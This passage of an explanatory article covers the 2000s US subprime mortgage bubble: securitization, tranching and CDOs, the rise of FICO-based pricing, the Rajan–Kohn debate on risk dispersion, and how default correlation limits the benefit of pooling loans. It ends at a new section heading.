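# The 2000s subprime mortgage bubble and the assumption that more borrowers meant less risk

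## What were subprime mortgages, loan pools and tranches?

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower with a weak credit record, at a higher interest rate than borrowers with good credit pay. American lenders had made such loans for years, but in the early 2000s they began to make far more of them. They sold most of the loans to firms that pooled them and issued securities backed by the pools. Banks, insurers and pension funds in many countries bought the securities. When US house prices turned down in 2006, borrowers defaulted in large numbers, and by the autumn of 2008 the trouble had become a general financial crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, called the collapse of the housing bubble "the spark" for the crisis.

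Part of the case for lending to so many more people was statistical. A lender cannot predict whether one borrower with a recent bankruptcy will keep up a mortgage, but it may be able to estimate what percentage of several thousand such borrowers will default. It can then charge them all enough interest to cover the expected losses and treat the loans together as a fairly predictable investment. How predictable they are depends largely on what the borrowers have in common.

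### The borrower and the loan

In 2001, US bank regulators listed the signs of a subprime borrower. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) reproduces the list, and one item could be enough: two payments 30 days late in the past year, or one payment 60 days late in the past two; a foreclosure, repossession or written-off debt in the past two years; a bankruptcy in the past five; debt payments that take half or more of the borrower's income; or a FICO score of 660 or below. The company Fair Isaac computes the FICO score from a person's history of borrowing and repaying, and a higher score indicates a safer borrower.

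Before lending, a lender checks whether the borrower is likely to repay and whether the house would cover the debt if not. This check is called underwriting, and the credit score is one part of it. Autor (2025), in *Adverse selection and subprime lending*, quotes guidelines on using the score from Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored buyer of mortgages: above 660 the borrower had a good credit reputation, between 660 and 620 the underwriter should look harder, and below 620 the file called for a "thorough, cautious review". Underwriters also looked at the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the price of the house) and at documents. Full-documentation loans came with an inventory of income, debts and payment history, while low-documentation loans came with much less and so were nicknamed "liar loans".

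Alt-A, or near-prime, mortgages went to borrowers who had smaller credit blemishes than subprime borrowers, or who had decent scores but could not or did not want to prove their income. The term "nonprime" covers both Alt-A and subprime mortgages. The median credit score was about 705 in Alt-A pools and 615 in subprime pools, according to Mayer, Pence and Sherlund (2008), in *The Rise in Mortgage Defaults*. But around 70% of Alt-A loans lacked full documentation, twice the subprime share.

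Ashcraft and Schuermann follow one real pool through the whole process. It held 3,949 subprime loans totaling $881 million. New Century Financial, then the second-largest subprime lender, had made the loans in the second quarter of 2006. The average loan was $223,221 and the average FICO score was 626. More than half of the borrowers were replacing an existing mortgage with a larger one and taking the difference in cash.

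Most of the loans were variants of the "2/28", which had a fixed rate for two years and then a rate that moved with the market for 28 years. For a plain 2/28 loan of $225,000 on this pool's average terms for that type, the monthly payment began at $1,701. Even if market rates did not move, it would rise by 14% in month 25 and be 26% above its starting level by month 31. Ashcraft and Schuermann think lenders probably offered such terms to people who were already stretched because they expected the borrowers to refinance before the increase, which would require a willing lender at the time.

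### Who was paid, and who bore a default

New Century earned fees from the borrower at closing and then a profit when it sold the loan. A lender might sell loans with a balance of $100 million for $102 million, because the buyer expects years of interest. Until the sale, New Century funded itself with short-term credit from a "warehouse" lender, typically a bank, which held the mortgages as collateral. After the sale, others generally bore the loss if a borrower defaulted, unless New Century had misdescribed the loan. It had signed 26 promises about the loans and had to buy back any loan that breached them, and by August 2007 it had bought back one loan.

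The buyer was a subsidiary of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which acted as arranger. It sold the loans to a trust, a legal entity that existed only to own them, to keep the mortgages out of any bankruptcy of New Century or Goldman. The trust raised the money by selling mortgage-backed securities, which pay investors from a pool of mortgages. Turning a loan pool into securities that investors can buy is called securitization. An arranger earns fees and whatever investors pay above face value. It also hires and pays the rating agencies.

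From then on the borrower made monthly payments to a servicer, Ocwen, which also pursued late payers and handled foreclosures. Ocwen took an annual fee of half a percent of the outstanding balance (about $4.4 million at the start) before investors were paid. If a borrower stopped paying for good, Ocwen foreclosed and sold the house, and the trust bore any shortfall.

A small shortfall did the investors no harm. The mortgages paid 8.30% on average, while the trust owed 5.55% to investors and 0.64% to servicers and on an interest-rate hedge. The remaining 2.11% a year absorbed the first losses. Beyond that, losses fell on the investors in a fixed order, and this is what tranches are for. A tranche is one layer of claims on the pool. Junior tranches take losses first, senior tranches last. The New Century pool had seventeen of them, which fall into these groups:

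| Tranches | Share of the pool | Standard & Poor's rating | Pool losses the group could withstand before losing principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (five classes) | 79.35% | AAA | 20.65% |
| M-1 to M-3 | 9.20% | AA+ to AA− | 11.45% |
| M-4 to M-6 | 4.90% | A+ to A− | 6.55% |
| M-7 to M-9 | 3.45% | BBB+ to BBB− | 3.10% |
| B-1 and B-2 | 1.70% | BB+ and BB | 1.40% |
| X | 1.40% | none | 0% |

The middle layers were very thin. Tranche M-8, rated BBB, was worth $11 million. It would start losing principal once losses (net of the spare interest) passed 3.90% of the pool, and would be wiped out at 5.15%. For taking this risk, its holders received one percentage point over a benchmark bank lending rate, compared with 0.07 points for holders of one of the AAA classes.

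A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower or a security is to pay what it owes. The highest rating is AAA, and ratings of BBB− or higher count as investment grade. Many pension funds could hold only investment-grade securities. Standard & Poor's said its AAA rating should mean the same credit quality on a securitized issue as on a corporate bond. But *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) cites a count by the rating agency Fitch in which roughly 60% of all structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues.

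### Two bonds

Nearly four-fifths of a pool of subprime loans can be rated AAA because the claims on the pool take losses in a set order. With pooling alone, every investor would own a share of the pool, and every share would be as risky as the average loan. Coval and colleagues show how the ordering works with the smallest possible pool.

Suppose two bonds each pay $1, or nothing if they default, and each has a 10% chance of default. A bank pools them and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim pays only if both bonds pay. The senior claim pays unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of both happening is 10% of 10%, or 1%, so the senior claim has a tenth of either bond's chance of default.

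Now suppose that the defaults are perfectly correlated, so either both bonds default or neither does. The senior claim then defaults 10% of the time, just like the underlying bonds, so pooling and tranching have not made it any safer.

Real cases lie in between, and default correlation measures where. It is a number, ρ, that says how strongly the default of one loan goes with the default of another (0 for independent defaults, 1 for perfectly correlated ones). If each bond defaults with probability p, the chance that both do is

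p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p at 10%, a correlation of just 0.1 raises the senior claim's risk from 1% to 1.9%. Neither bond has changed, so an analyst who studied each one separately would have no way to notice the increase.

The junior claim has a 19% chance of default when the bonds are independent and a 10% chance when they are perfectly correlated. Adding the senior claim's chance of default gives 20% in both cases. Tranches move risk from one investor to another without removing any of it, and the correlation determines how much the senior claim carries.

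A third independent bond improves the picture. The senior claim now fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the junior one 27.1%, so that two-thirds of the money sits in claims safer than any of the bonds. (Whether bigger pools go on delivering this depends on why borrowers default together.)

### The second pool

The AAA tranches sold easily, but the BBB tranches did not, because they were among the first to take losses. Banks responded by creating a buyer for them, the collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. A CDO is a second pool, made in this market mostly of tranches of mortgage-backed securities, that its makers divide into tranches again. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* quotes a Credit Suisse banker who told a conference, "So we created the investor." CDOs ended up buying virtually all of the BBB tranches on offer.

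The two-bond example extends to this step. An issuer could pool the junior claim, which has a 19% chance of default, with an identical junior claim on two other bonds, then split the new pool into senior and junior claims. If all four bonds are independent, the new senior claim has a 3.6% chance of default (19% of 19%), which makes it safer than the original bonds even though it is built from the riskiest part of each pool. If all four are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%. Coval and colleagues point out that each further round of pooling and splitting also magnifies any error in the underlying estimates.

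At this stage, a manager chose the securities for the CDO and took a yearly percentage, a bank earned fees for underwriting the deal and selling the tranches, and the agencies charged for rating them. Nearly all of this income rose with the volume of business, though some managers' fees depended partly on results. Those who stood to lose included hedge funds, which often bought the bottom layer, and other CDOs, which bought much of the middle. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS often kept the top layer. The insurer AIG also took on risk by selling credit default swaps on CDO tranches, contracts in which it agreed to cover an investor's losses in return for a regular premium.

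The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission traced one such chain. An A-rated tranche of a Citigroup mortgage-backed security went into a CDO called Kleros Real Estate Funding III, which UBS underwrote, along with junior tranches of many other securities. At least half of the tranches Kleros III issued with ratings below AAA then went into other CDOs. A missed mortgage payment then had to pass through three sets of tranches before it reached an investor other than a CDO, and that investor had little chance of identifying the homeowner.

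### From 2000 to 2008

Subprime lending was already controversial at the start of the decade. Specialist lenders made about 700,000 loans a year between 1998 and 2000, and in 2000 the federal housing department reported "growing evidence of widespread predatory practices". Long-term interest rates then fell until the end of 2003, and lending of every kind rose. Prime lending peaked in 2003, while nonprime lending continued to grow.

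Mayer and colleagues counted 1.1 million subprime loans made in 2003 and 1.9 million in 2005. Their count of Alt-A loans rose from 304,000 to 1.1 million over the same two years. By value, nonprime loans rose from 10% of all new mortgages to 32%. The true numbers of loans were higher, because the counts include only loans that were packaged into securities, and about a quarter of subprime loans never were.

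Subprime securitization grew faster than subprime lending. In 2001, lenders made $190 billion of subprime loans, and the subprime securities issued that year equaled 46% of that amount. In 2006, they made $600 billion, and the securities issued equaled 75%. By then, subprime loans made up 23.5% of all mortgage lending, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

The market began to turn in the middle of 2005, when mortgage rates started to rise and house prices began to climb more slowly. Nonprime lending levelled off in 2006, and house prices peaked in the second quarter of that year, while New Century was making the loans in the pool above. Early in 2007, an unusually large number of its borrowers were missing their first payments. On 2 March its warehouse lenders asked for more collateral, which New Century could not provide, and it filed for bankruptcy a month later. In the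 week of 9 July, the rating agencies downgraded tranches in almost half of the comparable deals from 2006, including the junior tranches of the New Century pool. Nonprime securitization stopped in the second half of the year, and so did the refinancing that the 2/28 loans depended on.

By July 2008, more than 21% of subprime mortgages were at least 90 days behind or in foreclosure, up from 5.6% three years before. JPMorgan Chase had already bought the investment bank Bear Stearns in March, in a hurried deal with government guarantees. In September, the government took control of Freddie Mac and its sister company Fannie Mae, Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and the government rescued AIG.

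At each stage, from the lender's price for a loan to the AAA on a CDO, somebody was relying on a crowd of borrowers to behave as a crowd with known odds. That reliance contains three assumptions. They have no standard name as a set; call them the uniform-population assumption. Few people in the business would have signed all three as written, so the question to examine is how far they lent, rated and invested as if all three were true, and how far the borrowers proved them wrong:

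1. Loans in a pool carry the same risk.
2. New borrowers resemble earlier ones.
3. Defaults are independent of one another.

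## How did loans come to be treated as interchangeable, and who said this spread risk?

Before securitization, a bank typically funded a home loan from its deposits and kept it until the borrower repaid. The loan was hard to sell because much of what the bank knew about the borrower stayed with the bank, so a buyer would have had to investigate the loan afresh. Nobody could do that for several thousand loans at a time. Buyers needed a description of the loans they could trust without opening the files, and federal agencies were the first to provide one on a large scale.

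### From rulebooks to credit scores

Poon (2009), in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, traces this history from the Depression onward, using trade journals, official documents and interviews with former employees of Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score. The Federal Housing Administration started insuring mortgages in 1934. A second federal body, founded in 1938, bought mortgages from lenders, which could then lend the money again. It became Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company, in 1968, and Freddie Mac followed in 1970. Poon cites Carruthers and Stinchcombe (1999), in *The social structure of liquidity*, for the general point that the federal government played an important part in making the mortgage market liquid, meaning that the owner of a mortgage could find a buyer without much trouble or delay.

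Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made loans interchangeable partly by telling lenders which loans they would buy. Their detailed underwriting guidelines graded loans A for prime and A−, B, C or D for anything weaker, and the two companies bought only A loans. An A loan from any of the country's thousands of lenders could then replace another in a pool. The companies also promised investors timely payment of interest and principal, in return for an annual fee of about 0.2% of the outstanding balance.

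The guarantee probably did as much as the rulebooks to make the loans interchangeable. An investor who would be paid even if a borrower defaulted had little reason to ask whether some borrowers were more likely to default than others. Golding, Green and McManus (2008), in *Imperfect Information and the Housing Finance Crisis*, note that the guarantee took the place of tranches. "Jumbo" loans, which were too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, had no such guarantee, and their issuers divided the pools into tranches.

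The grades were less uniform than they looked, because each lender interpreted the rules for itself. Two Standard & Poor's analysts quoted by Poon wrote that one lender's A− "looked a lot like" another lender's B. Credit reports added to the problem because mortgage brokers, who earned commission on completed loans, could merge reports from several credit bureaus and "cleanse" the result. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac responded with more rules, until, according to a former Fair Isaac specialist, a lender who followed them to the letter would never have made a loan.

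In 1995, Freddie Mac built FICO scores, which brokers could not edit, into its new underwriting software. That July, it announced a rough threshold of 660 for prime loans. The scores leave out income and occupation, but in Freddie Mac's own studies, borrowers with scores under 620 were 18 times more likely to enter foreclosure than those above 660.

Fannie Mae adopted the same threshold in October. Industry insiders said it had little choice, because it was receiving loans that Freddie Mac had already rejected. These loans still met Fannie Mae's rules. A year earlier, the loans it received might have been a fair sample of all those that met the rules, but now that Freddie Mac had picked out the better ones, Fannie Mae was getting a worse group of borrowers under the same rules.

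Freddie Mac intended a FICO score of 660 as a soft minimum for choosing safe borrowers. But the scale runs from 300 to 850, so it also distinguished among borrowers below 660, much more finely than the letters B, C and D had. Poon calls the older practice "control-by-screening", in which the lender decides who gets a loan. Under "control-by-risk", the lender offers different people different terms. The subprime lender First Franklin's slogan for this was "Score it, price it, close it." Its chief executive argued in 1996 that a lender would earn more, at less risk, by pricing a subprime loan properly than by "jamming it into the prime pipeline".

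Investors would buy the resulting loans only if rating agencies also used FICO scores. Analysts had previously described a pool by features such as its average interest rate or how its loans were spread across regional housing markets. Standard & Poor's worked with Freddie Mac on the new software and released its own system around 1996, which assessed a pool loan by loan. It also offered to test other firms' underwriting software on a random sample of 10,000 to 15,000 loans and another 1,000 known to be bad. Because Standard & Poor's used FICO scores in these tests, software developers had a strong incentive to include them. Only 30% of nonprime mortgages had a credit score in their underwriting data in 1998, but virtually all did by 2003.

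Poon concludes that the private subprime market grew out of a tool that two cautious, government-sponsored companies had adopted for the opposite purpose. She documents this history well, but it is less clear how much of the boom the scores caused. Private firms issued $37 billion of subprime securities in the first quarter of 2003 and $114 billion in the first quarter of 2006, and by then lenders had been using the scores for years. The scores made lending on that scale feasible, but something else has to explain why it grew when it did.

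The scores also changed what lenders tried to find out about borrowers. Economists distinguish hard information, which lenders record in numbers, from soft information, which a loan officer learns but does not record. Bhidé (2017) argues that large-scale securitization is easier when lenders limit the information they use to judge borrowers. He compares this with the rules against insider trading, which reassure people buying shares that the seller does not know more than they do. If he is right, knowing less about borrowers helped the trade in loans, because a lender who knew only what was in the data file could not easily keep the good loans and sell the bad ones.

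### Averaging, dispersion and pricing

Defenders of this market made three claims that are easy to confuse, though a person could accept one without accepting the others. They said that a large pool averages out individual defaults, that selling the pool to many investors makes the banking system safer, and that credit scoring lets lenders charge each applicant according to their risk instead of refusing credit.

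The averaging claim is about the pool itself, and it holds under conditions that can be stated exactly using probability theory. Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, used it to explain why investors would buy loans they had not inspected. A pool's performance is fairly predictable, so if a seller secretly fills one with its worst loans, buyers can blame the seller for the bad result. A seller who wants to return to the market therefore has a reason to be honest.

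This argument works only if bad results are the seller's fault. If falling house prices damage every pool at once, a buyer can no longer tell a dishonest seller from an unlucky one.

Dispersion concerns who takes the loss. A bank that has really sold a loan takes no loss on it, even if every borrower defaults. So the claim can hold even if borrowers differ and their defaults are correlated, but it requires that the risk has left the banks and that the new owners can bear it.

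The best-known statement of this view is in the *Global Financial Stability Report, April 2006*, published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's financial system. A chapter on the markets in which banks passed credit risk to others described a "growing recognition" that spreading this risk had made the financial system more resilient. It cited "fewer bank failures and more consistent credit provision" as signs of this. The blog post *A couple of quotes* (2010) reproduces the passage.

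The IMF's Executive Directors had discussed the report that March, and *Summing Up by the Chairman* (2006) records that they agreed with it about the effects of spreading risk. They also noted that the markets had grown up in good times and that no severe downturn had fully tested them. Supervisors, they said, had too little information to measure how far banks had reduced their risk or to follow where it had gone.

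The same reasoning continued after subprime borrowers began to show signs of distress. In December 2006, the IMF wrote in a market update that securitization made it hard to identify who ultimately held the risk. It added that spreading the risk widely could soften the impact.

The claim about pricing is best known from *Consumer Finance*, a speech Greenspan (2005) gave as chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He said lenders would once simply have turned down the more marginal applicants, but credit-scoring models now let them "quite efficiently judge the risk posed by individual applicants" and charge for it. Scoring also made applications cheaper to assess, and lenders tended to pass the savings on to borrowers because of competition. Subprime loans had risen from 1% or 2% of all outstanding mortgages in the early 1990s to about 10%. Greenspan counted this as a gain because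 home ownership was at a record high and lending to minority and lower-income families had grown rapidly.

He also reported that consumer advocates objected that outsiders could not see how the models worked, and that the data were too rigid and incomplete, so a model might shut out people with little credit history or misjudge their risk. Greenspan answered that firms were already adjusting their scoring systems and collecting other records, such as rent payments. Lacker (2005), in *Community Affairs Research Conference*, was more guarded. Opening the same event a day earlier as president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, he described these markets as "in a state of flux", which made them particularly difficult to assess.

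There is some evidence that lenders did price by risk. Poon describes a 2004 study by two Standard & Poor's employees, who used the firm's records of 9.3 million mortgages. They found that interest rates rose as FICO scores fell, and that lenders made finer distinctions among nonprime borrowers than among prime ones. Poon remarks that it is somewhat circular to use FICO scores to show that a market organized around FICO scores is rational. The study does establish that riskier-looking borrowers paid more, but whether they paid enough depended on how many would default in a bad year, which the interest rates alone could not show.

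### What did lenders and investors treat as uniform?

Credit scoring was attractive because it let lenders tell borrowers apart, and a lender with dozens of price levels is acting on the belief that loans in a pool carry different risks. It would therefore be unfair to accuse Greenspan of assuming that borrowers were all alike.

The accusation that loans were treated as interchangeable fits the older prime market better than the subprime one, but the assumption was closer to the truth for prime loans. According to Golding and colleagues, prime borrowers were "relatively homogenous" in their down payments and credit scores, and the remaining differences had only a modest effect on how many would default or repay early. Prime pools could therefore trade much like a commodity. Subprime borrowers were "highly heterogeneous", and an outsider could not fully see the differences between them.

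Consider the 2/28 loan, with its low payments for two years. It suited a family that could not yet afford the full payments on a first home. It also suited a speculator, who could hold a house cheaply for two years, sell at a large profit if prices rose, and walk away at little cost if they fell. The two might have the same credit score and borrow on the same terms, but a fall in prices gives the speculator a reason to default that the family does not share. Lenders could not always tell which kind of borrower they had. When the rating agency Fitch went through the files of loans that had defaulted early, it found that 66% misrepresented the property as the borrower's own home. (Loans that fail almost at once are the likeliest place to find fraud, so the share among all subprime loans was presumably much lower.)

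Homeowners who took out larger mortgages also had different reasons for doing so. Some wanted to replace a roof, which might add to the value of the house, while others needed to pay ordinary bills after losing a job. Golding and colleagues think the reason could well help predict who would default, but lenders did not always require borrowers to state it.

Missing paperwork provides a more direct check, because Golding and colleagues can compare loans that looked similar on the main measures. They took adjustable-rate loans to borrowers with FICO scores between 590 and 660, for 80% to 90% of the value of the house, and counted how many had ever fallen 90 days behind:

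| Year the loan was made | Low documentation | Full documentation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 23% | 22% | 1.04 |
| 2003 | 15% | 13% | 1.13 |
| 2005 | 20% | 14% | 1.47 |
| 2006 | 20% | 11% | 1.85 |

The 2006 loans had had much less time to go wrong, so the useful comparison is within each row. An analyst studying the 2001 loans would reasonably have concluded that full documentation hardly mattered for borrowers with these scores. Among the 2006 loans, those with low documentation were nearly twice as likely as fully documented ones to run into serious trouble.

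Most lenders and investors assumed that loans with the same *recorded* features carried the same risk, and that those features would indicate the same level of risk as they had before. This is narrower and easier to defend than the first part of the uniform-population assumption, that loans in a pool carry the same risk, but it was still wrong for the loans in the table.

Years of success encouraged people to assume that borrowers would default independently of one another. House prices had risen across the country from the mid-1990s, and a borrower in difficulty could usually sell the house. Golding and colleagues suggest that this may have led analysts to see much of the risk in subprime securities as specific to each borrower, so that a large pool would average it out. Some critics at the time complained that the rating agencies were being too harsh on these securities. CNNMoney's *The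 risk fallacy* (2008) recalls "There has never been a nationwide real estate recession" as an industry mantra.

About CDOs, Golding and colleagues are more definite: both the agencies and the investors overstated what pooling could achieve. They add that some of the institutions that made CDOs kept large holdings of their own, which suggests that they believed in the product. (A bank may also keep what it cannot sell.)

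The IMF's Directors named subprime as the main area of concern in the mortgage market because its marginal borrowers, those who got loans only because lending had expanded, were exposed to rising interest rates and to "a stagnation or decline in house prices". Either could hurt all of these borrowers at once, but the Directors still judged that trouble in the weaker parts of financial markets was "unlikely to pose systemic risks". They were confident because risk was dispersed, and this reasoning did not require borrowers to default independently.

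### Rajan's warning and Kohn's reply

The most prominent warning came from Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's director of research, at a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2005. The conference was reviewing the Greenspan era, and Rajan spent much of his paper praising what finance had achieved in that time. He argued that new techniques had widened access to credit and, on balance, made the world much better off. He also thought the growing volume of hard information might more than make up for the soft information that lenders no longer collected.

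He worried about how the industry paid people. In the 1950s and 1960s, a bank manager earned a largely fixed salary and had good reason to be cautious, because nervous depositors could shut the bank down. Savers had since moved much of their money to investment managers, whose pay rose steeply with good returns and fell much less with bad ones. Savers also compared these managers with one another.

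Rajan expected managers to look for "tail risks", which pay a steady income in most years and cause a very large loss in a rare bad one. For example, a manager who sells insurance against defaults collects premiums and appears skilled until borrowers default. Rajan also expected managers to copy each other's investments, because a manager who loses money along with everyone else is unlikely to be dismissed for it. Low interest rates would increase the temptation by making the returns on safe investments look inadequate.

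He argued that banks would not restrain this behavior, because they could sell much of the risk they created and so had every incentive to supply whatever investors wanted. If the demand was for housing, they would provide the mortgages, "even if they are risky".

He also questioned whether spreading risk had made banks safer. A bank that sold its simpler risks usually had to keep part of them, typically the first losses, and it then used the freed space on its balance sheet to take on more complicated risks. His figures showed that American banks' earnings had not become steadier, and that banks in several countries were no further from default than before. He considered the chance of a "catastrophic meltdown" small but greater than it had been.

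Two of Rajan's points bear directly on pooling. He cited research on the 1998 financial crisis, when investments that had previously moved independently or in opposite directions suddenly fell together. An investor who had relied on the earlier correlations would have lost protection just when it was needed. Rajan also doubted that banks could supply cash in a crisis, since they now depended on the same markets as everyone else.

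Rajan's concern differed from the one about borrowers, though the two are compatible. He was thinking mainly of fund managers who behave alike, and he mentioned risky mortgages only as an example of what banks would supply. He did not predict that subprime borrowers in particular would default. But his argument implies that even a pool of loans to quite varied borrowers could fall sharply in value if its owners all had to sell at once.

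Kohn (2005), then a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied at the conference in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*. He distinguished investors' risk from risk to the financial system. Investors might choose to hold riskier assets, and the system could still be safer if the risk had moved to people willing to bear it. As evidence, he cited two decades of steadier output and inflation. He added that lenders had kept lending between 2001 and 2003, even though share prices fell unusually far and defaults rose. He also noted that the industrial country with the worst financial troubles of the previous fifteen years was Japan, where banks still dominated.

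Kohn was equally unconvinced by concerns about fund managers' pay. He argued that most managers worked for institutions that planned to be in business for a long time, and he expected those institutions to stop their staff from hiding risks or chasing quick gains. He thought rules on pay would be easy to evade and might backfire. He conceded that investors could become complacent and that disclosure mattered more as lending moved from banks, "with their specialized knowledge of borrowers", to markets.

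In the published version of his paper, Rajan says he does not want a return to bank-dominated finance, so the example of Japan does not rebut anything he proposed there. On pay, Kohn relied on employers to notice risks that, according to Rajan, managers chose because they were hard to see.

Others raised parts of the same worry. The Bank of England (2005) summarized a June speech by one of its officials, Paul Tucker, who thought securitization had helped diversify risk. But the Bank noted that risk could become concentrated again if a market's main participants took similar positions. In its 2007 annual report, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organization owned by central banks, suggested that lenders may have loosened their standards partly because they found it easier to diversify away credit risk. On that view, spreading risk also encouraged lenders to create more of it.

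Kohn's best evidence was the calm of 2001 to 2003, which was a reasonable test of the system he was describing but a poor test of mortgage pools. The shock of those years hit share prices hardest, while house prices kept rising, so most homeowners who fell behind could still sell for more than they owed. The episode did not show how the pools would perform if house prices fell.

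## When does adding more loans make a pool safer?

A large pool averages out individual defaults only under certain conditions. This section starts with a pool that meets all of them, then removes them one at a time.

Suppose every loan is the same size and has a 5% chance of defaulting within the year. On average, 5% of the pool defaults, whether it holds ten loans or ten thousand. Adding loans can only change how far the default rate in a particular year is likely to be from that average. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between an outcome and the average. It is the square root of the variance, which is easier to calculate with.

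### Independent loans

Score a loan 1 if it defaults and 0 if it does not. If the chance of default is p, the variance of this score is p(1 − p), or 0.0475 when p is 5%. The variances of independent loans simply add up, so the number of defaults among n loans has variance np(1 − p). The default rate is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². This leaves

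variance of the default rate = p(1 − p)/n.

If each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting in a year and defaults are independent, the standard deviation of the pool's default rate is 2.2 percentage points with 100 loans and 0.22 points with 10,000, so a pool 100 times larger has a tenth of the spread. The larger pool's default rate would fall between about 4.6% and 5.4% in 95 years out of 100. A rate of 10% would be 23 standard deviations above the average and would almost never occur.

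### Loans that default together

Now let every pair of loans have a default correlation of ρ. Each pair adds something to the variance, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of n. Dividing by n² therefore no longer makes the total vanish. Wunderer (2017), in *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools*, gives the derivation, which ends in

variance of the default rate = p(1 − p) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

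Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as the pool grows. The first does not contain n at all, so it sets a floor. The table gives the standard deviation of the default rate, in percentage points, for loans with a 5% chance of default:

| Number of loans | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| 100 | 2.18 | 3.07 | 5.32 | 7.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 2.28 | 4.92 | 7.58 |
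| 10,000 | 0.22 | 2.19 | 4.88 | 7.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2.18 | 4.87 | 7.55 |

If loan defaults have a pairwise correlation of 0.05, the first hundred loans provide nearly all the risk reduction that pooling can. No matter how many more the lender adds, the pool's default rate is never more predictable than that of 20 independent loans. In general, the limit is 1/ρ independent loans, where ρ is the correlation. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the standard deviation of a 10,000-loan pool's default rate about ten times what it would be if the loans were independent.

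Nickerson and Griffin (2017), in *Debt correlations in the wake of the financial crisis*, estimated a correlation of 0.12 between the loans in collateralized loan obligations, which are CDOs built from loans to companies. They report that rating agencies assumed 0.01 before the crisis and 0.03 after it. At a correlation of 0.12, even the largest possible pool spreads risk only about as well as eight independent loans would.

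Mortgages seem to be less correlated than that. Ventura and Varotto (2024), in *Correlation and Residential Mortgage Defaults*, studied loans that Freddie Mac had bought, comparing each loan's estimated chance of default in 2009–2011 with its chance in ordinary times. They measured "asset correlation", which describes how closely borrowers' ability to pay moves together and is larger than the correlation between defaults. Their estimates ranged from 0 to 13%, while international bank rules use a flat 15%. In regulators' model, an asset correlation of 15% converts to a default correlation of about 0.04 for loans with a 5% chance of default.

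So 0.05 is probably a little high for the mortgages Freddie Mac bought. It is harder to say whether it is high for subprime mortgages. Ventura and Varotto's averages were close to those in Cowan and Cowan's 2004 study of a single subprime lender, but that study was done before house prices fell.

Schmitt, Chetalova and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Risk and the Instability of the Financial System*, studied very large losses, which a standard deviation can hide. They took correlations from the share prices of 306 large US companies and calculated losses on portfolios of 10, 100 and infinitely many identical loans. The chance of an extreme loss soon stopped falling as the portfolio grew. They concluded that diversification "is bound to fail" for such portfolios, and that there was no reason to expect it to work better for realistic portfolios of mixed loans.

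The second conclusion is too strong, because a lender can lower the floor by adding loans that are exposed to different causes. The floor depends on the average correlation over all pairs of loans. Suppose half the pool is in Florida and half in Ohio, with a correlation of 0.05 between loans in the same state and 0.01 between loans in different states. The average correlation is then 0.03, and the floor is 3.8 points, compared with 4.9 if all the loans were in Florida, however many there were.

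Adding loans from a second state makes a pool safer only while the two states have separate troubles. Ventura and Varotto found that default rates in California, Nevada, Florida and Arizona rose about sixfold in the crisis. In most other states they roughly doubled, so a pool spread across the country would have done better than one concentrated in Florida, but its defaults would still have risen nearly everywhere at once.

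### Interchangeable and independent

Two loans are interchangeable ("exchangeable" in probability theory) if swapping them would not change any of the odds. They are independent if learning what happened to one does not change the odds for the other. These properties are easy to confuse, but the loans in a pool can be interchangeable without being independent.

Suppose that house prices rise in nine years out of ten, and each borrower then has a 1-in-30 chance of default. In the other year prices fall, and the chance is 1 in 5. Nobody knows in advance which kind of year is coming. Each loan still has a 5% chance of default overall, and all the loans are identical.

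If defaults are independent within a given year, the chance that two particular loans both default is 1/900 in a good year and 1/25 in a bad one, or 0.5% on average. If the loans were fully independent, it would be 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. Learning that one borrower has defaulted raises the chance that another will from 5% to 10%, because it makes it more likely that this is a bad year. The default correlation is 0.053, and all of it comes from a shared risk factor, house prices, rather than from borrowers affecting one another.

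Averaging still works within each kind of year. A pool of 10,000 such loans will almost always have a default rate within half a percentage point of 3.3% in one kind of year and within about a point of 20% in the other, so its rate will practically never be near the long-run average of 5%.

Credit risk specialists call pools like this "homogeneous". *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) uses the term for groups whose members share a default probability that varies, and default independently once that probability is known. *Moody's Correlated Binomial Default Distributions for Inhomogeneous Portfolios* describes a model in which the loans are exchangeable and every pair has the same default correlation. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that the events in any infinite sequence of exchangeable yes-or-no events share an underlying rate, which may be uncertain,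 and are independent given that rate. If the rate is uncertain, the events are correlated.

Making loans more alike may increase the correlation between their defaults. The 2/28 loans in New Century's pool dated from the same quarter, so their borrowers faced their first payment increases within a few months of one another. They would all need lenders willing to refinance their loans at about the same time.

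The lender's records have the same problem as its pool. Suppose it made 10,000 loans in each of the past five years and all five were good years, which has a 59% chance of happening. From those 50,000 loans it will estimate a default rate of 3.3%, with a standard error of less than a tenth of a point. But it has only five observations, one per year, for estimating what happens when house prices fall, and prices rose in all five years.

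In *Temporal Correlation of Defaults in Subprime Securitization*, Hillebrand, Sengupta and Xu (2019) modeled house prices as the common factor behind subprime defaults. They showed that when house price movements persist from one period to the next, default rates persist too. A run of good years is then weaker evidence that a pool is safe than the same number of independent years would be, and a lender cannot count on a good year soon offsetting a bad one.

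### New borrowers who are riskier

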